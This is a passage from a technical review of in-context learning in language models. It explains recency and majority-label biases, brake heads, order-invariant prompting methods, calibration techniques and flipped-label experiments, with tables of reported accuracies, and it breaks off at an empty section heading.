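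The brake heads counteract this gradient. In Qwen3-4B-Base, Gao and Gao knocked out 24 of them, in layers 22 to 34, and the model then gave higher probability to whichever label came last. The average margin rose by 1.39 nats, to almost three times its original value, while knocking out 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but knocking out the 24 strongest brake heads together raised it by 1.90.

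This rise in the average margin implies that the brakes also suppress the label that the readers have correctly retrieved. If they only opposed the last label, removing them would raise the margin when that label is the right answer and lower it when it is wrong, and the two effects would roughly cancel on balanced prompts. This broader suppression is consistent with Gao and Gao's comparison of the brakes to heads in earlier research that suppress copying in general.

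How well the brakes cancel the gradient depends on prompt length. With twelve examples, the two roughly balance. With six, the brakes are stronger, and the model leans away from the most recent label. The direction of a model's recency bias can therefore change with the number of examples.

### Why the average order effect can be zero

The average margin over many random orders is a poor test of order invariance, because on a balanced task a pull towards the last label helps as often as it hurts. This would be true even in a model with nothing to counteract that pull.

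A better test is to compare the margin across prompts that put the last matching demonstration at different positions. The brakes affect this comparison because, without them, the margin depends on how close that demonstration is to the query.

Even when the brakes cancel the readers' gradient on average, they don't cancel it in every prompt, because the gradient affects all the labels and the brakes respond mainly to the last one. The table shows this with six right and six wrong labels, a gradient of 0.7 nats from the first place to the last and, for simplicity, no class preference.

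| Places of the right labels | Their share of the attention to labels | Effect of the brakes on the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 12 | 59% | Lower it |
| 6 to 11 | 56% | Raise it |
| 1 to 5, and 12 | 44% | Lower it |
| 1 to 6 | 41% | Raise it |

The two effects oppose each other in the first and last rows and add up in the middle rows, once in favour of the right answer and once against it. The average share over the four orders is still 50%, and the brakes help as often as they hurt. This explains how the average margin could stay the same when Gao and Gao shuffled twelve demonstrations, even though the margin on half of the prompts moved by more than a nat. Shuffling also changes what the model stores at each label, because that depends on the earlier demonstrations.

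### A failed prediction about training

If the brakes exist to correct recency bias, training on prompts where this bias lowers accuracy should make them stronger. Gao and Gao tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B for 400 steps with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They trained one version on prompts with many demonstrations, where they expected recency bias to lower accuracy, and another on prompts with few. The training and test prompts used different classes.

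The readers changed in both versions, and knocking them out lowered the margin about three times as much as before. The brakes didn't become stronger, since knocking out the same 24 heads raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the version trained on many demonstrations and by 1.44 nats in the other.

The result makes a large increase in the brakes' strength unlikely, but a small increase is still possible because both intervals run from about 0.8 to about 2 nats. Four hundred steps are also very few compared with pre-training, so the brakes could still have developed over a longer period for the reason Gao and Gao suggest. They regard the origin of the brakes as an open question.

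### Habits learned from text

In ordinary text, the last few words are usually a good guide to the next one, so a model could learn to favour recent material without any architectural bias. It can also learn to continue an earlier passage when part of it reappears. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, separated these two tendencies in a test based on human memory experiments.

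One experiment gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle of the list. It measured each listed word's probability of being the next token, averaged over 5,000 shuffles so that associations between particular words would cancel out. A model with recency bias should favour words from the end of the list, while a model that continues earlier passages should favour the word that followed the repeated word's first appearance, about 250 places back.

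The second pattern was stronger. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, with seven to nine billion parameters, gave the highest probability to the following word, while Llama showed almost no preference. Probability rose only slightly towards the end of the list, in Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the following word had a probability of about 4%. Disabling the 100 heads with the highest induction scores lowered this to 1.4%, while disabling 100 random heads raised it to 6.9%. Induction heads are therefore an important cause of the tendency to recall the following item. They don't seem to cause the preference for the end of the list, because disabling either set of heads often made that preference stronger. Bajaj and colleagues don't determine its source.

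Training clearly affects these patterns. The base version of Mistral tended to repeat the current word, and the tendency to favor the following word appeared only after instruction tuning, which did not change the architecture.

The same heads also matter in a few-shot task. Bajaj and colleagues showed models lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and had them copy a new list. The instruction-tuned Llama moved on to the correct next letter 98% of the time. Disabling 50 induction heads reduced this to 28%, while disabling 50 random heads reduced it only to 90%.

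The connection to labelled examples is indirect. At the last arrow, the tendency to recall the following item makes every label that followed an earlier arrow a candidate, but it doesn't favour the later ones. A position gradient like the readers' could then break ties between equally good matches.

### Taking position out of the attention scores

Yu and Ananiadou removed the positional part of the match score from the twelve heads they had identified as reading the labels in Llama-7B and GPT-J. These heads then gave less attention to late labels and more to early ones, which is direct evidence that position encoding contributes to recency bias.

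The correction lowered the standard deviation of accuracy across four orders of the demonstrations by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J. On SST-2, Llama-7B's standard deviation fell from 30 to 18 percentage points.

These spreads are far larger than the roughly two points Li and colleagues measured, because "foo" is the right answer to every query in this experiment. A shift towards "bar" therefore lowers accuracy across the whole test, whereas on a balanced test it would help on some queries and hurt on others.

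The correction reduced the spread in the heads' attention by about 40%, considerably more than it reduced the spread in accuracy. Yu and Ananiadou attribute the remaining difference in attention to the shallow layers, where position affects which features reach the label tokens and the end of the prompt. Changing twelve later heads can't undo that effect. A smaller spread in accuracy also isn't an improvement in itself, since a method that made every order equally bad would reduce the spread to zero.

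### Processing demonstrations separately

A more thorough remedy is to keep the demonstrations apart, so that none of them comes before another. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, do this in four steps:

1. Run the model once for each demonstration, with only that demonstration and the query in the prompt.
2. Take the attention output at the last position from each run, at one chosen layer, and average these vectors.
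3. Run the model on the query alone and replace the output at the same layer with the average.
4. Let the remaining layers compute the answer.

The order of the demonstrations doesn't affect the method's result, because an average is the same in any order. The method also takes less time, because the amount of computation in attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. With four demonstrations on AG News, it took 513 seconds instead of 697. However, it needs extra labelled examples to choose the layer for each task and model.

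The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten runs with Llama-2-13B. The last column is for parallel context windows, a related method.

| Dataset | Ordinary prompt | Batch-ICL | Parallel windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 63.8 | 69.7 | 51.9 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 78.1 | 79.2 | 56.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 51.1 | 56.7 | 51.2 |
| AG News (four topics) | 30.5 | 31.4 | 25.5 |
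| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 52.4 | 56.5 | 63.8 |

Batch-ICL beats the ordinary prompt on all five datasets, but the ordinary prompt is a weak baseline here. Guessing would give 25% on AG News and about 50% on QNLI, so the model had learned very little from the demonstrations on either dataset. These results don't show that the method would improve a prompt that already works well.

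Batch-ICL mainly loses the interaction between demonstrations, which Bakalova and colleagues found to be important on some tasks, such as naming capitals. Arbitrary labels may be a particular problem because each run contains only one label, which appears once. In Gao and Gao's models, the readers retrieve labels poorly unless some label repeats, so averaging these runs might not recover a rule like "complaint gives bar".

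Zhang and colleagues recognise that interaction between demonstrations is useful, so they propose a version with several rounds. It feeds the average from one layer into each separate run at the next layer, then averages again. Two rounds cover every ordered pair of demonstrations, so they can influence one another without the result depending on their order.

*Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (2022) divides the demonstrations into windows. Tokens in different windows can't attend to each other, but the query can attend to all of them. The windows use the same position numbers, so none is closer to the query than another. Swapping two whole windows should therefore leave the answer unchanged, although the order of demonstrations within each window still matters.

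These windows were meant to fit more examples into models with short context limits. On classification tasks with more than six classes, three windows raised average accuracy by about 7 points in LLaMA models with 32.5 and 65 billion parameters. We can't attribute this gain to order invariance, because the models also saw more examples. The method seems less suited to reasoning. *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* (2023), which compares it with a simpler parallel ensemble, reports that chain-of-thought reasoning deteriorates when models use parallel windows.

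### One position for every demonstration

Set-based position encodings start every demonstration at the same position number. If demonstrations also can't attend to each other, shuffling them leaves each one's keys and values unchanged. The query's attention output is a sum over those values, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the answer stays the same apart from rounding errors.

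As in Batch-ICL, the demonstrations in this version can't provide context for one another. Letting them all attend to each other in both directions would fix this and keep the answer independent of their order, because shuffling would rearrange the same vectors without changing them. But a model trained with a causal mask has never processed tokens that attend to later ones, so it would probably need further training.

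Removing the causal mask among the demonstrations without changing the position numbers wouldn't be enough to give them equal influence. Wu and colleagues prove that when the first *K* tokens form a prefix, the cumulative weight converges to those *K* tokens together instead of to the first alone, and each keeps some influence. But the theorem doesn't show that their influence is equal, and ordinary position encodings would still distinguish the last demonstration from the first.

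### Training for robustness to order

Training could also reduce order sensitivity without changing the architecture. Each set of demonstrations would appear in many orders, and the loss would penalize differences between the model's predictions across those orders. Unlike Yu and Ananiadou's correction, this could change how the early layers store information. Demonstrations could still interact, but the training couldn't guarantee identical answers across orders, especially for prompts longer than those in training. It requires access to the model's weights.

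Gao and Gao's fine-tuning experiment didn't directly penalise differences between orders, but it suggests that training with such a penalty may not change the parts one expects. A model could reduce the penalty by flattening the readers' gradient, strengthening the brakes, or relying less on the demonstrations altogether. A test of the method would therefore have to measure accuracy as well as consistency.

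All of these methods also remove or weaken information that order sometimes carries. If the labelling rule changes halfway through a prompt, an exactly order-invariant model can't distinguish the newer rule from the older one. Worked solutions arranged in a particular order, as in Chung and colleagues' experiments, would lose any benefit from that order.

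## Label balance and the correction for it

Giving every demonstration the same position would remove order effects, but the answer could still depend on how many carry each label. The additive baseline doesn't have this dependence, because six complaints and two compliments that follow one rule give the same total as four of each. Real models lean towards the more frequent label, a tendency known as majority-label bias.

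### When following the majority is right

Suppose a company draws eight customer messages at random, and six turn out to be complaints, with the label "bar", and two compliments, with the label "foo". The next message is then probably a complaint too, even before anyone reads it. If every possible frequency of complaints was equally plausible at the start (a uniform prior), the expected frequency is

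$$P(\text{bar})=\frac{n_{\text{bar}}+1}{n_{\text{bar}}+n_{\text{foo}}+2}=\frac{7}{10}$$

In log-odds, that is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats in favour of "bar". A good learner adds this to the evidence in the message itself, so it should change the answer only when that evidence is weak. If the wording favours "foo" by 2 nats, the total still favours "foo" by 1.15 nats. If the wording favours "foo" by only 0.5 nats, the learner should answer "bar".

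This calculation assumes that the examples are a representative sample. Someone who writes a prompt by hand may include six complaints because complaints were easy to find, in which case the number of complaints contains no information about the next message. The prompt usually doesn't show how the examples were chosen, so a pull of up to 0.85 nats is a defensible guess. A much stronger pull is an error whether or not the sample is representative.

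The effect of label imbalance on a model's score also depends on how accuracy is measured. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026), a preprint, uses a dataset in which a model judges whether each step in a piece of reasoning is correct. The prompts contained 128 to 1,024 earlier steps, of which 66% to 95% were correct. Correct steps were also more common among the queries, so a model that always answered "correct" would have high ordinary accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones, would be only 50%. But if 95% of steps are correct, the base rate alone justifies a pull of 2.9 nats toward "correct". A model that follows the base rate will do well on ordinary accuracy and may do badly on balanced accuracy, even though it hasn't misread the examples.

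### How strong the pull is

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews, then tested it on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. When the prompt had more examples of one label, the model gave that label far too often. Recency bias could outweigh this effect. With three positive examples followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of the answers were "negative".

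In two of their other results, the model favored the example labels more than the base rate can justify. On questions about facts, such as where a person was born, the same model repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although repeating one was correct only 24.7% of the time. On DBPedia, which has 14 topics, its accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model frequently repeating the single example's label. With a uniform prior over the topic frequencies, one example should raise its topic's probability only to 2/15, or 13%, compared with 7% for each of the others.

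They also identified common-token bias, a preference for label words that occur often in the training text. DBPedia has the same number of items on each topic, but GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often GPT-3 chose a label word had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the word is on the web. This bias exists even without any examples in the prompt, so balancing the examples can't remove it.

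The shape of the effect varies in more recent models. *BiasICL* (2025) reports that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, predicted malignant tumours more often as the share of positive examples in the prompt grew, and that the relationship was close to linear.

In the preprint *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) found a sudden jump instead. They used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether another model's answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They kept the same 200 answers per dataset and changed only the judge's four examples. The table shows the percentage of answers accepted.

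| Judge's examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 "Yes", 3 "No" | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 "Yes", 2 "No" (one set) | 55.5 | 61.5 |
| 2 "Yes", 2 "No" (another set) | 55.0 | 66.0 |
| 3 "Yes", 1 "No" | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Human consensus | 56.5 | 63.5 |

By the formula above, a three-to-one majority justifies a shift of 0.69 nats in either direction, so the effect should be roughly symmetric. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards "Yes", and that a majority of "No" examples must first overcome this bias. But a judge with this bias should also accept too many answers when its examples are balanced, and this one accepted about as many as the human annotators did.

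The jump also comes from a single set of examples, whose question types differed from those in the other sets. In a separate test with one example per prompt, "Yes" examples raised acceptance by 5 to 7 points on average, but acceptance on NExT-QA varied by 18 points depending on which example the researchers drew. The preprint is good evidence that a judge's examples can inflate scores, but weak evidence that they never deflate them.

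### How repeated labels collect more attention

The readers' attention formula already implies a pull towards the majority. If a label of the query's class gets *e<sup>L</sup>* times as much attention as any other label, then

$$\ln\frac{\text{attention to the right label}}{\text{attention to the other label}}=L+\ln\frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{other}}}$$

where *n*<sub>right</sub> and *n*<sub>other</sub> are the numbers of examples with each label. Suppose the prompt has two "bar" examples and six "foo" examples, and the query is a complaint. The second term is ln(2/6), or −1.10, so the head gives more attention to "bar" only if *L* is above 1.10. A sharp reader with *L* = 2 gives "bar" 71% of the attention that goes to labels. A reader with *L* = 0.3, which is typical of the single readers that Gao and Gao measured, gives it 31%, compared with 57% if there were four examples of each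 label.

The count term resembles the base rate that an ideal learner would use, here −0.85 nats. A softmax over labels therefore follows the majority without a separate mechanism for counting. But the two quantities are in different units, because the count term affects attention and the base rate affects the margin. Repetition also opens the gate that lets readers attend to the labels at all, so the effect on the answer need not be proportional to the counts.

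Yu and Ananiadou checked this account in Llama-7B and GPT-J by removing one "foo" example from prompts with two examples per label. The heads that promote "foo" then gave less total attention to "foo", and those that promote "bar" gave more to "bar". Deleting a term from a softmax leaves more weight for the others, so this shift is nearly unavoidable and doesn't show that attention causes the bias.

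Their correction is a better test. For each of the twelve heads they had identified, they took what the head copies from the scarcer label, multiplied it by

$$a=0.03\times\frac{\text{number of examples with the commoner label}}{\text{number of examples with the scarcer label}}$$

and added the result directly to the model's final vector. With four examples of one label and three of the other, *a* is 0.04. They then measured how much accuracy changed when they removed a "foo" or a "bar" example from a balanced prompt. The correction reduced this change by 29.1% in Llama-7B and 14.9% in GPT-J, which average to the 22% that they report as the reduction in majority-label bias. On a financial-news dataset, it made GPT-J more sensitive to the removal.

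Most of the bias therefore remained. The boost may have been too small, or the bias may also come from parts of the model outside those twelve heads.

### Components that always give the same answer

A model can favour a label for reasons that have nothing to do with the examples. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts are Greater Than Sums*, split the logits into the direct contributions of the model's components, which are its attention heads and feed-forward blocks:

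$$\text{logits}=\sum_j g_j$$

Here *g<sub>j</sub>* is what component *j* adds to each label's score. The component's prediction is the label with the highest score in *g<sub>j</sub>*, and each component has its own accuracy. Across eight classification tasks, 29.1% of the components in Llama-2-7B, 26.4% in Llama-2-13B and 22.8% in Mistral-Instruct-7B predicted the same label for every query.

Some of these components predicted "negative" for every query even when all the examples in the prompt were positive, and others did the reverse. They add a fixed preference instead of following the majority. The percentages don't measure how strong that preference is, because a component that adds almost nothing counts as much as one that adds a lot, and components with opposite preferences can cancel each other out.

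### Prompts with only one label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), a preprint from May, studies the most extreme label imbalance. The main task was to name an animal from a description such as "barks, fetches sticks". All eight examples had the label "cat", and the query described a dog. Liu tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and counted an answer as correct if "dog" was more probable than "cat".

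Five of the models scored 0% or 1%, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 12%. With balanced labels, the six models scored 51% to 86%. The low end of that range is close to guessing, so Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% to 0%, is the clearest case. Scores dropped similarly on three other tasks, including sentiment.

A strong pull towards "cat" is reasonable here, even though a score of 0% looks irrational. Eight identical labels justify a base rate of 9/10, or log-odds of 2.2 nats, and, as Liu acknowledges, they also fit the rule "always answer cat". Nothing in the prompt indicates that "dog" is a possible answer.

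Liu then used four labels ("dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish") to test what happens when the right answer is missing from a more varied set. The table shows percentage accuracy on descriptions of dogs.

| Labels in the examples | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, balanced | 78 | 78 | 92 |
| Only "cat" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cat", "bird" and "fish" | 1 | 44 | 46 |

In Liu's interpretation, a model treats the labels in the prompt as a complete list of allowed answers. Pythia-1B fits this description. But Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B chose "dog" almost half of the time even though it wasn't a label in the prompt, so they seem to strongly favor the prompt's labels while still allowing other answers.

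The limit was stricter with nonsense labels. When the examples used a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models gave these five words 42% to 67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should return to "dog", because no coherent rule corresponds to such a mixture. But a learner could also reasonably expect another odd word, so this result doesn't rule out Bayesian inference.

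A single example with the right label could undo the effect. It raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed directly before the query, but made no difference at the start of the prompt. Using more examples that all had the same label didn't help. Pythia-1B, the only model in this test, still scored 0% with sixteen of them, compared with 65% when the labels were balanced.

To see where the answer changes inside the model, Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B. In layers 9 to 11, "dog" was ahead of "cat" on nearly every query, even when all the examples had the label "cat", but by layer 14 it was ahead on none. Liu concludes that the model first computes the right answer and then overrides it. However, the test used only descriptions of dogs, so it would give the same result if the middle layers favoured "dog" whatever the animal. This is a real possibility, because accuracy also fell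 from about 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end when the labels were balanced.

The evidence on the later layers is stronger. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs at the last position from a run with correct labels into the run with only "cat" labels. Copying them in three of the sixteen layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the run with correct labels. Most of the effect evidently comes from attention to the labels.

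### Dividing out the bias

If a prompt pushes every query towards the same label by the same amount, measuring that amount makes it possible to remove it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' sentiment prompts, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive. Raising the threshold for "positive" from a probability of 0.5 to 0.68, a shift of 0.75 nats, gave an accuracy of 94%, because the model's probabilities already separated the two kinds of review well and only the threshold was wrong.

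Finding that threshold took labelled data. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed to avoid this need, estimates the bias by replacing the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". The label probabilities for this input, *b<sub>y</sub>*, measure the bias of the whole prompt. The calibrated probability of label *y* is then

$$q_y=\frac{p_y/b_y}{\sum_k p_k/b_k}$$

where *p<sub>y</sub>* is the original probability. Suppose a model gives a query probabilities of 0.6 for "bar" and 0.4 for "foo", and gives "N/A" 0.7 and 0.3. The ratios are 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.39 for "bar" and 0.61 for "foo", so the answer changes. In log-odds, the method subtracts the bias from the margin: 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44 nats.

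Contextual calibration also assumes that the test labels are balanced. Given six "bar" examples and two "foo" examples from a representative sample, an ideal learner would assign exactly 0.7 and 0.3 to an input without content, because the base rate is its only evidence. Contextual calibration removes this correct inference as if it were a bias, which makes it the wrong correction for a stream of messages that really are 70% complaints. Anyone who knows the true frequencies can multiply the calibrated probabilities by them and normalise again, which in this example restores the original 0.6 and 0.4.

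Zhao and colleagues averaged the bias over three empty inputs: "N/A", a blank string and a placeholder for a masked word. The table shows GPT-3's mean accuracy in percent with four examples in the prompt, before and after calibration.

| Dataset | GPT-3 2.7B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 43.3 → 71.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 |
| TREC (6 question types) | 25.8 → 38.6 | 60.2 → 69.7 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 61.0 → 66.0 | 84.6 → 86.9 |
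| SST-2 (sentiment) | 59.1 → 79.9 | 93.6 → 94.3 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 44.0 → 54.5 | 58.7 → 60.4 |

The large model gained almost nothing on SST-2, where it was already accurate. With eight examples, calibration slightly lowered its accuracy on both SST-2 and RTE.

The choice of empty input affects how much calibration helps, since no text is completely neutral. On SST-2 with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration. It rose to 69.1% when "the" was the empty input and to 79.4% when it was "the man."

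Calibration also helped with Liu's one-label prompts, but not on every task. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and from 0% to 60% on the animal task, but didn't rise on a negation task. With balanced labels, the same model scored only 56% to about 80% on the animal task, depending on the experiment, so calibration recovered most or all of what balancing the labels would have achieved there. Liu attributes the missing 40 points on that task to an effect that calibration can't correct, but the negation result is better evidence of such an effect.

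Long labels cause a different problem. The probability of a label is the product of its token probabilities, so a two-token label whose tokens each get 0.6 gets only 0.36. According to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), contextual calibration mainly suits tasks with few, short labels, often of one token each. The paper proposes calibrating the entire label instead.

### Better estimates of the bias

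Words from a task's subject matter, such as "charged" and "phone", might make a model lean towards one label even in a random jumble. An input such as "N/A" can't reveal this bias, which Fei, Hou and colleagues named domain-label bias in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023). Their remedy, domain-context calibration, builds meaningless inputs from random words in the task's own texts. According to *Beyond Performance* (2024), the procedure repeats this 20 times and uses the average probabilities to estimate the bias.

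Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, estimated the bias from a batch of real queries instead of artificial inputs. If the average probabilities over the batch are 0.7 for "bar" and 0.3 for "foo", the method takes these as the bias. It needs no labels and almost no extra computation. *Batch Calibration* reports better results than earlier calibration methods on more than ten tasks, using Google's PaLM 2 language models and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. But an unbiased model would produce the same averages on a batch in which 70% of the messages are complaints, so this method also depends on balanced queries.

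According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), Zhou and colleagues found that the two older methods can misjudge the bias in tasks with more than one sentence. This is probably because two empty inputs still have a meaningful relation to each other. For example, if a model must decide whether two sentences are paraphrases and both are "N/A", the right answer is "yes".

All three methods usually measure the bias once and apply it to every query. This works poorly when each query comes with its own examples, because the balance of labels then changes from query to query. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, estimate the bias for each prompt from how unexpected its labels are:

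$$\text{surprise}_j=-\ln p(y_j\mid x_j,\ \text{examples before } j)$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* and *y<sub>j</sub>* are the input and label of example *j*. A label the model already gave a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11 nats, and one it gave a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30 nats. An unexpected "bar" should therefore shift the model further towards "bar" than an expected one does. In tests on four datasets, adding a more surprising example did tend to shift the predictions further towards its label. Tan and colleagues also noticed a general shift away from recent labels, which is what brake heads would produce.

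The method has three steps:

1. Read the surprise of every label from a single pass through the prompt.
2. Feed the sequence of values, with signs that mark which label appeared, to a small recurrent network.
3. Add the network's output for each label to that label's log-probability for the query.

The recurrent network learns its correction from labelled examples, as does another method, LinC. The table shows average accuracy in percent over eight datasets. Each prompt had three examples, which Tan and colleagues chose because they shared words with the query.

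| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Contextual, measured for each query | 72.8 | 78.2 |
| Batch | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| LinC | 76.8 | 79.6 |
| Surprise | 78.7 | 81.0 |

Contextual calibration lowered accuracy in ten of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset. The largest drop, 7.7 points, was in detecting spam comments. That task has only one text per query, so the problem with sentence pairs can't fully explain the losses. The large gains with GPT-3 in 2021 evidently don't carry over to every newer model and prompt.

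Surprise calibration never lowered accuracy in these tests, but its gains were uneven across datasets. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 3.5 points, but half of that came from MNLI, where accuracy rose from 67.0% to 81.2%. Without MNLI, the average gain would be 2.0 points. LinC is the fairest comparison because it also uses labelled data, and surprise calibration beat it by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.3 in the larger.

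Surprise may not be the main reason for the gain. Tan and colleagues also tested a version that set the size of every surprise value to one, leaving the network with only the labels and their order. Across the first four datasets, accuracy fell by less than a point on three and rose by 0.7 points on MNLI. The sequence of labels thus seems to contain most of the information the network uses.

### Learning weights for the model's components

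Chang, Thomason and Jia correct the model's components instead of its final probabilities. Their method, component reweighting, replaces the plain sum of contributions with

$$\text{logits}=\sum_j w_j g_j$$

All weights start at one, which reproduces the original model. With 24 labelled examples, three or four go into the prompt and the rest are used to train the weights. A penalty pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. The language model stays unchanged, and training takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

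They compared this with a trained form of calibration that learns only one weight per label from the same examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent over eight tasks.

| Model | 3–4 examples in the prompt | All 24 in the prompt | Trained calibration | Component reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 75.0 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 77.8 |

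In all three models, the extra labelled examples helped more when used to train a correction than when used as demonstrations. Trained calibration, which adjusts only two to four numbers, achieved about three quarters of the improvement over the short prompt. The prompts already had balanced labels, so much of what it corrected must have come from the model's fixed preferences, the wording of the template or the particular examples. Learning separate weights for more than a thousand components added another 0.6 to 2.1 points.

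## The competing pull of what label words mean

Calibration can remove a bias that pushes every query towards the same label. But a fixed correction for each label can't remove the effect of what the label words mean, because that effect depends on the query. If the labels are "positive" and "negative", their meaning pushes favourable reviews towards "positive" and unfavourable ones towards "negative". Usually there is no reason to remove this effect, because the demonstrations use the words in the ordinary way. But then we can't tell from a right answer whether the model got it from the demonstrations or from its training.

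### Flipped labels

Flipping every label in the demonstrations sets the two influences against each other:

```
A moving film with a superb cast -> negative
Two hours I will never get back -> positive
The jokes fall flat from the first scene ->
```

When the demonstrations use flipped labels, a model that follows them answers "positive" for a negative review, while a model that follows the ordinary meaning of the words answers "negative". Unlike random labels, flipped labels follow a consistent rule, so a learner with no preference between the flipped and ordinary labels would learn either equally well.

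Studies that flip the labels in demonstrations differ in which answer they count as correct. A model that follows the demonstrations perfectly scores 0% if the usual label counts as correct and 100% if the flipped label does. With either scoring method, 50% on a two-label task means that neither the demonstrations nor the labels' usual meanings dominate.

### Large and small models in 2023

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex models and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. On six two-label tasks, they gave the models sixteen demonstrations per class and flipped a growing share of their labels, but still counted the usual label as the right answer.

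Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often didn't drop below chance, even when every label was flipped. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model. If it had followed the flipped rule as reliably as the usual one, it would have scored 9.7%, so word meaning still had some influence. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override word meaning emerges with scale.

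They divided the models into large and small partly based on the results. The accuracy of the biggest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing, and they counted it as small because it behaved like the smaller ones. The sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models weren't public. PaLM gives a cleaner comparison because its three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, differ only in size. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with sixteen demonstrations on other model families and also found that flipped labels affected larger models more.

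Wei and colleagues also replaced the label words with "foo" and "bar", so the models could learn the task only from the demonstrations. This reduced accuracy a little in large models and more in small ones. On RTE, the two smaller PaLM models scored close to chance, while the largest did much better.

The smallest Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar". But with flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, whereas PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues inferred that instruction tuning strengthens the influence of both the examples and word meaning, but word meaning more. This can't hold for every kind of instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned.

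### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy can make a gradual change look like a sudden one. Suppose demonstrations with flipped labels lower a small model's margin for the usual label from 3 nats to 0.5 on every query. Its accuracy stays at 100%, although its probability for the usual label drops from 95% to 62%. If the same demonstrations lower a larger model's margin from 3 nats to −0.5, its accuracy falls to zero. Judging by accuracy alone, the flipped labels seem to affect only the larger model, but its margin fell just one nat more than the small model's.

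Kossen and colleagues therefore also measured entropy, which is the uncertainty in the predicted probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_y p_y\ln p_y$$

If a model gives two labels probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy of its prediction is 0.20 nats. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.61 nats, although the top answer is the same.

They counted the flipped label as right and found that models could learn to predict it better than chance, including some models that Wei and colleagues would have called small. But the predictions levelled off at a lower confidence than with the usual labels. The table shows, in nats, how much higher the entropy was with flipped labels when the prompt was full.

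| Model | SST-2 (sentiment) | Financial news (sentiment) | Hate speech | AG News (four topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| LLaMa-2-13B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| LLaMa-2-70B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The maximum entropy is 0.69 nats with two labels and 1.39 with four, so several of these gaps are large. Larger models had a smaller gap on SST-2 but not on the other tasks. A larger model may also be more certain with the usual labels, which would widen the gap even if it learned the flipped rule better.

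Kossen and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations can't overcome the preference from training, disputing Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override it. Much of this disagreement is about the word "override". Wei and colleagues meant that the model mostly gives the flipped answer, while Kossen and colleagues expected its confidence to keep rising as the evidence accumulated. A model can do the first without the second. The two groups do disagree about small models, because Kossen and colleagues found clear changes in models whose predictions should have stayed the same on Wei and colleagues' account.

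Telling the models in an instruction that the labels were flipped helped at first, but the advantage disappeared with more demonstrations. With "A" and "B" as labels, the models learned either assignment equally well. They learned these labels more slowly than the usual ones but faster than the flipped ones, as expected if the preference comes from the meaning of the words.

### Smaller models since then

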